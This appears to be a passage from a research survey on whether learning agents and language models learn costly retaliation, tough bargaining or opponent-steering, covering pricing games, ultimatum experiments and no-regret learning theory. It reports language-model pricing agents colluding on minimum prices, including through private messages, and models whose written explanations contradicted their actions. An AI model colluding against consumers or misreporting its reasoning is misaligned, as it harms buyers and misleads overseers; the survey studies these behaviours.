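*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* comes closer to testing whether agents learn to fight at a loss. It describes sellers that learned to match price cuts, and also examines whether they could learn a harsher response. They trained against a fixed program that undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half the periods. Matching its cuts didn't stop the program from undercutting. It stopped for ten periods only if the learner charged at least 0.1 less than both the competitive price and the program's own cut price. Charging this little reduced the learner's profit at first, but early in an episode it would have earned more overall than matching.

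| Learner | Runs that learned the costly price war |
|---|---|
| Small language models | 0 of 9 |
| Q-learners with the same amount of practice | 1 of 50 |
| Q-learners with 30 times as much practice | 49 of 50 |
| Small language models made to fight after one cut in ten | 4 of 4 |

The language models didn't learn to respond to price cuts with price wars because they hardly ever tried it. In each run, the model chose a war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies to a cut, too seldom for training to reinforce it. When the researchers replaced one reply in ten with a war and trained the model as if it had chosen that reply, it learned to fight in every run. But in three of the four runs, it fought only in situations like those where the researchers had made it fight.

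So reinforcement learning can produce costly escalation against a rival that backs down, provided the learner tries fighting often enough. The requirement that the rival back down is demanding. The researchers programmed this rival so that a price war was certain to deter it, whereas a rival that is still learning may not react so reliably. In their two-price version of the original game, den Boer and colleagues calculate that strategies with punishment can be stable only once each seller makes fewer than about half its choices at random. A rival that moves at random will undercut again whatever happened last time, so fighting doesn't work if the rival experiments too much.

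### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of each firm in a similar two-firm market. They prompted the model to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention retaliation. In each period, the model received past prices and its own notes from the period before. Prices ended up above the competitive level. They were higher when the prompt stressed profit again than when it included a reminder that undercutting usually increases sales.

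The models' notes suggest that the models were avoiding price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affect behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound sessions to an early period and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices.

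This is decent evidence that the notes influence prices, but weaker evidence that fear of retaliation does. The replacement sentences also advised against cutting prices, and that advice alone could have raised prices. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars. A seller that keeps its price up because it expects retaliation is responding to a threat rather than making one to build a reputation.

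Fish and colleagues also found that a seller tended to follow its rival's price down or up for several periods, which looks like punishment and reward. However, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* reproduced the evidence for punishment with a model instructed to consider only the current period's profit, an instruction that gives it no reason to deter rivals.

The same study repeated the forced-cut test on language models. Because a model's replies vary at random, the researchers copied a running market along with its random seeds, forced a cut in one copy and compared the two. They judged that only one of nine pricing agents guided solely by a prompt, GPT-5.2, punished the cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximizing its current profit would have matched only about 37% of it. GPT-5.2 didn't respond this way when told to consider only the current period, which suggests that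 it retaliated for the sake of later profits. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

The models' written responses were a poor predictor of their behavior. GPT-5.2's responses mentioned price wars or retaliation 46% of the time. Some other models' responses mentioned them up to 16% of the time, but those models never retaliated when a rival cut its price.

Results also depend on how a developer sets up the agent. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that agents can settle on high prices when they see their rivals' past prices and reply with a single price, while agents set up to search for a good price tend towards the competitive level.

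Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Agents without a direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

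Price matching can deter undercutting, since a seller gains few customers from a price cut that everyone copies at once. But a language model can also easily start copying visible prices out of habit, and Anthropic notes that agents built on the same model often make the same choices. Researchers could force one seller to cut its price and see whether the agents match it. They could then run the test on a second set of agents told to ignore the future, to see whether the first set matched the cut to protect later profits.

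### One rival and no audience

In the two-seller games, only the rival that suffers retaliation could learn from it. But in the forced-cut test on Q-learners, the rival has a fixed Q-table and remembers only one period, so once prices have recovered it will treat the other seller exactly as before. Any learning about undercutting must have happened during training.

The sellers don't carry their behaviour over to new partners either. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired trained sellers and let them go on learning, the extra profit fell from 85% of the cartel level to about 20% before partly recovering. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-paired sellers without further learning, average prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. These results show that the high prices depended on the particular pair, but they don't test reputation, because the new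 partner had no information about how the seller had treated its old one.

Adding more sellers to these markets doesn't make it easy to tell whether a seller is punishing the one that deviated or warning the others, because a price cut hurts every competitor at once. With three or four Q-learning firms, Calvano and colleagues saw longer and generally harsher price wars. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) describes a forced deviation by one of several electricity producers. The others bid lower for a while when demand was low, but did not respond effectively in a scenario with medium demand.

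Calvano and colleagues also tried a version in which an outside firm enters and leaves the market at random. Unlike the entrants in the chain-store game, this firm does not choose whether to enter, so a reputation for price wars could not keep it out.

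## Refusing low offers in ultimatum and bargaining games

A bargainer that refuses a low offer loses the whole offer, whereas matching a price cut costs a seller almost nothing. In the ultimatum game, the simplest bargaining game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, say 10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) reports that most proposers offer 40–50% of the sum and that about half of responders refuse offers below 30%. A responder who cares only about money and plays once should instead accept any positive offer, because refusing leaves them with nothing, and a proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible. Some responders may refuse because they dislike unequal shares, in which case they would refuse even if nobody found out.

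### When a refusal pays

Refusing a low offer can raise a responder's later earnings if future proposers know about the refusal. Suppose proposers offer a responder 2 out of 10 until it has refused k times, and 4 from then on. The responder gives up 2k by refusing and gains an extra 2 in each later game, so it comes out ahead only if more than k games remain after the kth refusal.

With k = 3 and ten games to play, a responder that accepts everything earns 20, while one that refuses three times and then accepts earns 7 × 4 = 28. With only five games, the totals are 10 and 8. A responder that gives up after two refusals loses 4 without getting higher offers, so an agent learning by trial and error may abandon the strategy just before it would have worked.

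If the same proposer makes every offer, it only needs to remember the responder's refusals for the responder to build a reputation with it. If each offer comes from a new proposer, the responder can't gain a reputation with observers until they learn of its earlier refusals.

### Populations that learn to refuse

Responders can keep refusing low offers even when doing so does not build them a reputation. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) simulated large populations of proposers and responders who split a sum of 40. Each responder had a minimum it would accept. Agents met at random and knew nothing about each other's past. Strategies that earned more than the average in their population became more common. Starting from an even mix of strategies, proposers ended up offering 9, a little over a fifth of the sum, although the smallest possible offer was 1.

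This happens because proposers are under more pressure to learn than responders are. When a responder refuses an offer of 4, it loses 4 and the proposer loses 36, so proposers soon stop making such offers. Responders who would refuse them then lose nothing by it, so they have little reason to learn to accept them. A few such responders are enough to deter a low offer. A proposer keeps 31 by offering 9 and 32 by offering 8, so offering 8 earns less on average once more than one responder in 32 would refuse it. By this stage, actual refusals are extremely rare.

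The result depends on how often agents make mistakes. Gale and colleagues let a small fraction of each population pick up strategies suited to some other game. When 1% of proposers and 10% of responders did so, the usual offer was still 9. With 1% in both populations it was 7, and with 1% of proposers and 0.01% of responders it was 1. They argue that responders are likely to be the more careless side, because they have less at stake when offers are low. Starting habits also matter. When all responders began by accepting any offer of 3 or more, offers generally settled at 3.

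Responders in this model never gain by refusing an offer. So even if trained agents turn down low offers and proposers have learned to treat them well, that is not enough to show that the agents are building a reputation.

Nowak and colleagues simulated a game in which proposers can learn what a responder has accepted before. Each of the 100 players has a usual offer and a minimum it will accept, and players that earn more leave more offspring. A fraction w of the population hears about each accepted deal. A proposer makes its usual offer unless it knows that the responder once took less, in which case it offers that smaller amount. Occasionally it also tries a slightly lower offer to see whether the responder will take it.

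When w was zero, both the offers and the minimums responders would accept fell close to zero. As w increased, both rose towards an even split. The same two players never need to meet twice, so this effect comes from reputation with observers. Observers hear about accepted deals, so a responder refuses low offers to avoid looking soft.

However, the even split depends on an extra assumption that players in the simulation can't demand more as responders than they keep for themselves as proposers. Nowak and colleagues explain that without this restriction, a high level of information would push offers towards the entire sum. A proposer that knows the responder's exact minimum has to meet it, so the responder effectively sets the offer. Public information therefore rewards tough responders in general, and only the restriction stops them from demanding more than half.

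Offers collapse here without information but settle at a fifth of the sum in the 1995 model, probably because the two models treat mistakes and time differently. Nowak and colleagues average over 100,000 generations, with constant mutation in both roles, so some proposers always make low offers and responders who refuse them keep losing the share they were offered. Gale and colleagues also expect the minimum offer to prevail in the very long run.

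Repeated play with one partner can also support fair offers. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) analyses pairs in which each player reacts to the other's last move. In a single round, only the unfair split is evolutionarily stable. In repeated games below a critical expected length, proposers and responders who comply with their partner's last move can sustain an even split. Above that length, the stable responder demands half regardless of what the proposer does.

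### Reinforcement learners that set their own minimum

*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Q-learners would discover this for themselves. Two learners play repeatedly and take turns as proposer. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum while the responder picks one of those fractions as the minimum it will accept. Both then see what the other chose, and their Q-tables use the last round's choices as the state.

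Most pairs settled on an even split when they learned slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight. When they gave future rewards little weight, responders accepted 0.3. More responders came to demand half when the low offer was smaller: almost all did when it was 0.1 rather than 0.3, about 80% when it was 0.25, and roughly half when it was 0.45. Averaging over their settings, Zheng and colleagues found that offers below a fifth of the sum had about an 80% chance of being refused.

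The learning process resembles the example with k = 1. A pair is dividing the sum, with 0.3 going to the responder and 0.7 to the proposer. The responder tries demanding 0.5 and gets nothing in that round. In some pairs, the proposer then raises its offer and the split stays even, while in others it doesn't and the responder goes back to accepting 0.3. If the responder keeps its role and one refusal is enough, it loses 0.3 now and gains 0.2 in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, refusing increases the responder's total discounted payoff if 0.2γ/(1 − γ) > 0.3, or γ > 0.6.

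This is fairly good evidence that simple learners can give up reward now to change how a partner treats them. Dasgupta and Musolesi's learners, by contrast, never learned to punish when punishing lost them 3 points. The ultimatum learners had an easier problem because they faced the same partner again straight away and their tables recorded their own last demand. A later gain could therefore raise the value stored for demanding more.

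The set-up also gave them an unusual advantage. The proposer sees the responder's minimum even after a successful deal, whereas a real buyer who pays 75 doesn't learn whether the seller would have taken 70. And because the responder sets its minimum before it knows the offer, it never has to turn down a sum it has already been offered.

None of this involves observers. Zheng and colleagues also placed 50 learners in a row, each playing with its two neighbours, and more than 80% of choices were again fair. But each learner kept a separate table for each neighbour, so toughness towards one could not affect what the other expected. In the study's main example, refusals had become rare by about round 60,000 because proposers and responders had learned to make compatible choices.

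*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a related study on a grid, in which learners nudge their offers and the minimums they accept up or down. Learners that valued past experience and future reward generally reached fairer splits in this study too. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives Q-learners fairness as a second objective alongside payoff. If such a learner refuses a low offer, it may be pursuing fairness directly, so its refusals are poor evidence that it is giving up payoff now to get better offers later.

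### Language models as responders

Language models also often refuse low offers, even when they play only once. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes several studies in which models refused them unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximizers. How closely the models resembled people varied with the model and the prompt. A model that refuses in a one-shot game can't be doing so to get better offers later. It may be copying human behaviour from the many descriptions of this game in its training data.

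*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) provides some support for this. The researchers steered models towards sadness or disgust and then offered them less than half of various sums. Most models refused more often than in a neutral state, as people do, although the emotion doesn't change the payoff from refusing. The paper suggests that the models' training data may already contain the known effects of emotion on the ultimatum game.

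Models can also follow the payoffs closely. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested three copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B, each instructed to maximize the payoff of the group it represented. One copy chose a plan, and all three voted on it. If any copy voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. Across 120 votes, the models passed all 37 plans that improved on the fallback for everyone. Each of the other 83 plans would have left one group worse off than the fallback, and that group's representative vetoed it.

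Before each vote, the representative most at risk publicly asked for its favourite among the plans that helped everyone. In 16 of the 37 cases where a plan passed, it got a less favourable plan and still voted yes. Accepting such a plan rather than holding out is the right choice in a game with no later rounds. However, Ali had screened the model for its ability to vote according to its payoffs and showed each voter an explicit comparison with the fallback. A model without that help might do worse.

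The evidence from repeated games is less clear. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), 300 pairs of language-model agents with human-like profiles played ten rounds of the ultimatum game. The agents refused low offers much more often than high ones. The overall refusal rate peaked at 19.0% in round 7, then fell to about 2% by the end. The average offer dropped from 40.0 to 26.9 over the ten rounds.

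We would expect refusals to fall late in the game if responders refuse in order to get better offers later, because no offer follows the last round. We would also expect this if responders had got used to low offers. If they were trying to get better offers, the strategy seems to have worked poorly, since offers fell by a third. To measure how a refusal affected later offers, researchers would need to compare the offers that followed refusals with those that followed acceptances of the same amount.

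A better experiment would show some responders' replies to later proposers and keep the others private. Nobody appears to have published such a test of language models in the ultimatum game. Two studies of other games suggest that a visible record of past replies might not help the responder much. In *CoopEval* (2026), which tested models in social dilemmas, reputation was much less effective at sustaining cooperation than repeated play with the same partner. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest sellers, because the language-model customers didn't enforce honesty.

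### Imitation and reward pull apart

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of imitation from those of incentives. A buyer and a seller haggle over the price of an item for up to ten rounds. Neither knows the other's limit, and either can walk away. The researchers first trained Qwen3 models to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then trained them with reinforcement learning as they bargained against GPT-4.1.

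The larger of their two models changed dramatically as a seller. These are the percentages of negotiations that ended in a deal when a profitable one was possible:

| Training stage | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 95.5% |

After imitation training, the model took a larger share of the gains in the deals it closed, but holding out lost it so many deals that it gained less overall. Before training, it closed 97.3% of negotiations with GPT-4.1 and captured 39.4% of the gains in those deals, or about 38% overall. Imitation-trained sellers captured between 51% and 68% per deal, depending on the price range and the opponent. But with only 49.3% of negotiations ending in a deal after imitation training, even 68% per deal yields about 34% overall.

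Reinforcement learning removed the habit of walking away. Walking away earned none of the reward for bargaining, and because each negotiation was separate, it could not improve a later offer. The training went too far in the smaller model. When no profitable deal was possible, that model, as a seller negotiating with o3-mini, made a deal anyway in 6.5% of negotiations, up from 0.25% after imitation training. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which treated a sensible walk-away and a loss-making deal alike.

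These results suggest that a language model can learn from examples to refuse low offers, even without an incentive to do so, and that reinforcement learning on isolated deals tends to remove this habit. They don't show whether reinforcement learning would preserve or strengthen the habit if later opponents could see earlier refusals.

### Stubborn bargainers and delay

In an ultimatum game, only one side can refuse. When both sides can make demands and wait, both may try to look tough. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, extend the reasoning of the chain-store game to this case. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less, and ordinary players imitate that type. If the two demands add up to more than the total available, each player waits for the other to concede.

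In equilibrium, after any concession at the very start, player i gives in at a constant rate:

λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1)

Here αᵢ and αⱼ are the shares that the two players demand, and rⱼ is the rate at which player j discounts the future. The numerator is what j loses per unit of time by not taking the share i has left for it. The denominator is the extra share j gets if i concedes first. When i concedes at this rate, j is indifferent between waiting and giving in.

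Suppose both players demand 6 out of 10, both discount the future by 10% a day, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 a day. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn, and after about 23 days only stubborn players are left. An ordinary player expects to earn 4, because it does no better by waiting than by conceding at once. Two ordinary players therefore expect to earn 8 between them and lose the other 2 to delay.

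A small advantage in reputation has a large effect in this model. If one player's chance of being stubborn rises to 5% while the other's stays at 1%, the other player concedes immediately with a probability of 80%. The first player's expected earnings rise from 4 to 5.6, even though it is almost certainly bluffing. In the full model, players also choose which stubborn demand to imitate. Delay disappears as the chance of meeting a stubborn type approaches zero, so long stand-offs require a real possibility that the other side won't move.

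A player has even more to lose by conceding when others are watching. In *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), one player is in two public disputes at the same time. If she concedes in one, she reveals that she is ordinary, and both disputes end immediately. Before conceding in one dispute, she therefore has to consider what she would lose in the other.

Few experiments examine whether AI agents delay or give up deals to build a reputation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures delays and failed deals in supply-chain bargaining against a benchmark in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a profitable deal exists. Slower agreement could be a sign of posturing or of poor bargaining.

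Poor bargaining seems to explain the failures in Ali's experiment better than deliberate holding out does. All 83 failed votes followed a proposal that would have made one group worse off. Without extra help, proposers chose a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games, though picking at random would have done so about half the time. When Ali showed them how many groups would gain under each plan, the figure rose to 31 of 60. This help should not have made such a difference if the proposers were holding out deliberately.

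A tough opening can also be a bluff that the agent soon drops. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament among five leading models of 2025. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then made larger concessions than any of them. It closed 95.6% of possible deals and took 77% of the gains in those deals. It succeeded by asking for a lot and then backing down, which the stubborn type in Abreu and Gul's model never does.

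Asking the models why they refused low offers may not reveal their reasons. In bargaining experiments with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, *Who Should Know What?* (2026) found 11 cases in which a model accepted an offer while recommending rejection in its written explanation.

Researchers could instead vary the proportion of an agent's opponents that are programmed never to concede, and tell the agent that proportion. In the example above, raising the proportion from 1% to 5% should make an ordinary bargainer much more likely to concede at the start. An agent that holds out only because it has copied tough negotiators would have no particular reason to react to the change.

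## Paying now to steer an opponent that learns

A stubborn bargainer in Abreu and Gul's model gains by changing what the other side believes about it. Many learning algorithms don't form such beliefs. They keep a running score for each of their own actions and favour the one with the highest score, so another player can shift those scores by the way it plays. Doing this may lower that player's payoff at first, and theorists have worked out how much it can gain in return.

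### Ten crashes in Chicken

Suppose two players play Chicken repeatedly. Each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one goes straight, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. One player is a simple learner. After each round, it adds up what each of its two actions would have earned against the other player's moves so far, then plays the action with the higher total in the next round. The other player, which theorists call the optimizer, knows that it faces a learner.

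The optimizer swerves in the first ten rounds, so the learner's totals reach 30 for going straight and 20 for swerving. The learner therefore goes straight, and an optimizer that keeps swerving gets 1 a round from then on. If the optimizer goes straight instead, they crash. Each crash adds 1 to the learner's total for swerving and nothing to its total for going straight, so ten crashes bring the totals level, and the learner then swerves if it breaks ties that way.

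| After round | Learner's total for going straight | Learner's total for swerving | Optimizer's gain compared with always swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 (ten crashes) | 30 | 30 | −10 |
| 25 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 | +30 |

The optimizer loses 10 during the crashes. It then gets 3 a round instead of 1, so it breaks even after five more rounds. In general, an optimizer that has swerved k times needs k crashes to make the learner swerve, and another k/2 rounds to recover the loss. Going straight therefore leaves it better off only if more than 1.5k rounds remain.

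### What regret measures

Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines the regret per round after n rounds as

(1/n) × [ total from the best single action in hindsight − learner's actual total ]

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds n grows, whatever the other player does. The learner in the example uses a rule called "follow the leader", which is not no-regret. In some games, an opponent that can predict the learner's next action could ensure that this action yields 0 and another yields 1 in every round. Hartline shows that every rule without randomness has the same weakness.

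A common no-regret rule, exponential weights, plays each action with a probability proportional to (1 + ε)^(U/h), where U is the action's total payoff so far, h is the largest possible payoff and ε sets how fast the learner adapts. With ε = 1, the learner would have a 91% chance of going straight after the optimizer's ten swerves. That chance would fall to 50% if the optimizer then went straight ten times, and to 9% after twenty. With ε tuned to the length of the game, the expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k / n) for k actions and n rounds. For 10,000 rounds of this Chicken game, that limit is about 0.05 per round.

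A learner can have no regret and still do badly. Suppose the learner in the example also went straight in the first ten rounds. By round 25 it has earned 30 + 0 + 5 = 35. Always swerving would have earned it 35 and always going straight 30, so its regret is zero, although it now gives way every time. The calculation holds the optimizer's moves fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the optimizer went straight only to make the learner swerve, and might have stopped if the learner had held firm for longer. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, note this drawback and add that people still commonly use such learners.

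### Securing the Stackelberg value

The natural benchmark for the optimizer is its Stackelberg value, the most it could get if it publicly committed to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, and the other player then chose its best reply. Theorists usually assume that the other player breaks ties in the optimizer's favour. In the Chicken game, the optimizer would commit to going straight and the other player would swerve, so the value is 3.

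Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an optimizer can get almost this much from any no-regret learner without announcing anything. If V is the Stackelberg value and the game lasts T rounds, the optimizer can guarantee itself at least (V − ε)T, for any ε above zero, minus a term that grows more slowly than T. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take the optimizer's Stackelberg strategy, α, and the learner's reply to it, b. The learner may be indifferent between b and some other action, so α alone might not lead it to play b.
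2. Find a second strategy, α′, against which b beats every other action by at least some amount κ.
3. In each round, play α with probability 1 − δ and α′ with probability δ. Any reply other than b now costs the learner at least δκ.
4. If the learner kept choosing other replies in a fixed share of rounds, its regret per round would never shrink to zero. So those replies make up a vanishing share of a long game.
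5. The optimizer therefore averages close to V, minus a loss proportional to δ, which it can make as small as it likes.

The second step assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that for each action, no mixture of the others does at least as well against everything the optimizer might play. The theorem also assumes that there are two players, each with a fixed, finite set of actions, that the optimizer knows both players' payoffs, and that rewards count equally whenever they arrive. The optimizer doesn't need to know which no-regret rule the learner uses.

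In Chicken, the optimizer can go straight every time instead of mixing. Each time the learner also goes straight, it gives up the payoff of 1 it would have earned by swerving, so the number of crashes can't exceed its total regret. For an exponential-weights learner tuned to 10,000 rounds, the expected number of crashes is at most about 500. The optimizer then averages at least 2.85 a round, compared with 2 if both had always swerved.

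### Getting more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues also show that mean-based learners can be exploited even more. These learners rarely play an action whose total payoff is well below another's. Over T rounds, if an action's total trails another's by more than γT, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Exponential weights and several other popular learning rules are mean-based.

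Their example is a game in which the learner has three actions. This is a version of it with a small number filled in, giving the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second:

| Optimizer's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. It can't get this by commitment, because the learner's best reply is Mid if the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time. If the optimizer plays Bottom half the time or less, no reply gives the optimizer more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

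Suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that picks the action with the highest total. After the first half, the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right. Five rounds of Bottom erase Left's lead, and the learner switches to Right. Mid gains 1 a round in the second half, but from −500 it catches up only as the game ends. The optimizer collects 2 a round for almost the whole second half, or about 990 in total.

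This manipulation involves no escalation. During the first half, the learner plays Left, and both of the optimizer's actions earn 0 against Left, so the optimizer gives up nothing. An agent can therefore steer a learner very profitably without ever taking a loss, so evidence of steering alone does not show that an agent accepted losses to build a reputation.

The learner again ends with almost no regret, since playing only Mid or only Right over the whole game would have earned it no more than 0. But replacing every Right with Mid would have earned it about 495 more. Swap regret measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it occurred, with a better one. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the optimizer can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The same limit holds against any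 no-regret learner in constant-sum games, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. It also holds when a no-regret learner has only two actions, because it then has no swap regret either.

Developers can build in this protection, since Hartline describes a standard method for converting any no-regret rule into one without swap regret. But it only keeps the learner from losing more than it would to an opponent that openly commits to a strategy. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, point out that the optimizer's best long-run plan against a learner without swap regret is to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round. In Chicken, that means going straight every round, so the learner eventually gives way and still ends up with 1 a round.

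### Several learners, unknown payoffs and hard planning problems

The guarantee weakens when the optimizer faces more than one learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners who each get 1 if they match each other and 0 if they don't. They can match in two ways, one worth 1 to the optimizer and the other worth 0. The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 1 if ties are broken in its favor, but the learners can choose the match worth 0 in every round without regret. In a second example, the learners cycle through three combinations of actions and the optimizer averages −1/3, although its Stackelberg value is 0 even if ties are broken against it.

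D'Andrea proves that an optimizer can still secure a lower benchmark if the learners satisfy a condition close to having no swap regret. This benchmark is calculated by assuming that the learners settle on the stable pattern of joint play that is worst for the optimizer. But both examples provide little evidence about intimidation, because the optimizer in them has only one action and so can't influence anybody. They show that coordination among learners can hurt an optimizer, but not that a group is harder to scare than a single learner.

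Not knowing the learner's payoffs is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the other player in Chicken gets 1.5 from a crash rather than 0. It would never learn to swerve, and an optimizer that kept going straight would lose 1 in every round. After 50 crashes, the optimizer might not know whether it faces such a player or a slow learner. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that no method secures the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner when the optimizer doesn't know the learner's payoffs, even if it has narrowed them down to two possibilities.

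An optimizer that knows something about how the learner updates can spend an initial period working out the learner's payoffs and then commit to a strategy, but this may take a very long time. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner is mean-based, but only polynomially if the learner has no swap regret. A mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so an optimizer that wants to see its response to a new strategy must first play that strategy long enough to outweigh the optimizer's earlier play.

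Even an optimizer that knows everything may be unable to compute its best plan. A mean-based learner's next move depends mainly on its running totals, so the optimizer has to find the most profitable sequence of totals it can bring about. Assos and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come close to the best sequence against exponential weights. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.) *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to optimizers that may randomize in every round.

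The proof uses a game in which the optimizer repeatedly invests rounds with no reward to raise the learner's total for one action, then earns rewards while the learner plays that action. But each investment permanently changes the learner's totals, and two incompatible investments together push the learner towards actions that give the optimizer no reward. Choosing a good set of investments is then as hard as finding a large group of points in a network with no two of them connected, which is known to be hard even to approximate.

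These are worst-case results about specially built games that grow larger as the horizon gets longer. They also concern finding the best plan, but an optimizer needs only a profitable one. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that the Stackelberg strategy is easy to compute when the payoffs are known. Bullying a learner in Chicken takes hardly any calculation, so the difficulty of planning gives learners little protection in that game.

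Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that when one player's gain is the other's loss, the optimizer can take its best immediate payoff in every round and still earn a total that falls short of the best possible plan by no more than the learner's total regret. In a long game like this, it therefore gains almost nothing per round by accepting losses to steer the learner. The incentive to escalate arises in games like Chicken, where a crash hurts both sides and the learner can avoid it by yielding.

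### Opponents that reason instead of learning

Economists had already reached nearly the same value for opponents that reason about whom they are facing. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider a long-lived player that meets a stream of opponents. Each opponent plays once, after seeing all earlier play, and thinks there is some chance that the player will always take its Stackelberg action (here a single action rather than a random mixture). The more patient the player is, the closer its guaranteed payoff comes to the Stackelberg value in every equilibrium. The chain-store game gives a similar result for one particular conflict. Its players move in turn, and the general theorem needs some modification for such games because opponents can't always distinguish a player's possible strategies by watching its play.

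*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a short proof that counts the opponents' mistakes. If an opponent thinks the player will take its Stackelberg action with a probability below q, and the player does take it, then by Bayes' rule the opponents' probability that the player is committed rises by a factor of at least 1/q. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this can happen at most log μ / log q times, where μ is the opponents' initial probability that the player is committed.

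In the Chicken game above, an opponent does better by swerving if it expects the player to go straight more than half the time. A crash therefore happens only when the opponent put that chance at half or less, so each crash at least doubles the probability that later opponents give to the player being committed to going straight. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, nine crashes bring it above one half, and every opponent swerves from then on. If it starts at one in a million, there can be 19 crashes first. With the one-in-a-thousand start and a discount factor of 0.99, the player averages at least 3 × 0.99⁹ = 2.74 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed average is only 1.16.

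The argument about patience applies to learners almost unchanged. A player that repeats one action can expect only a limited number of wrong replies before the opponent's beliefs or running totals adjust, and a player with enough rounds left can accept those early losses. Learners are easier to intimidate in one respect, because they don't need to suspect that the player is committed. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, an opponent that ruled out commitment might never give way, whereas a no-regret learner responds to the crashes regardless.

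Fudenberg and Levine's player builds a reputation with observers who learn from the fight, whereas Deng and colleagues' optimizer changes only the totals of the learner it is playing. Against a new learner, the optimizer would have to take the losses from crashes again, unless that learner had trained on records of the old games.

The theorem about no-regret learners resembles Fudenberg and Levine's theorem about short-lived opponents because a no-regret learner doesn't consider how its own moves will affect the player's later ones. It stays for the whole game but behaves much like a stream of opponents that each play once. Wolitzky explains that Fudenberg and Levine's result can fail when the opponent is long-lived too. Such an opponent might suspect that the player will go straight only until she gives way and will then punish her, in which case no number of crashes would persuade her to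 yield. A learner that looked ahead would have a reason to hold out, and if each side went straight to train the other, neither theorem would guarantee either of them anything.

The opponent's memory matters in both settings. Fudenberg and Levine's argument assumes that opponents can see all past play, but *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) proves a version that doesn't depend on how long their memory is. A mean-based learner's long memory both hurts and helps the optimizer, because the learner takes longer to intimidate but also longer to recover. In the first example, after the optimizer goes straight for 100 rounds, the learner would keep swerving through many rounds of gentler play.

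### Finding the plan by trial and error

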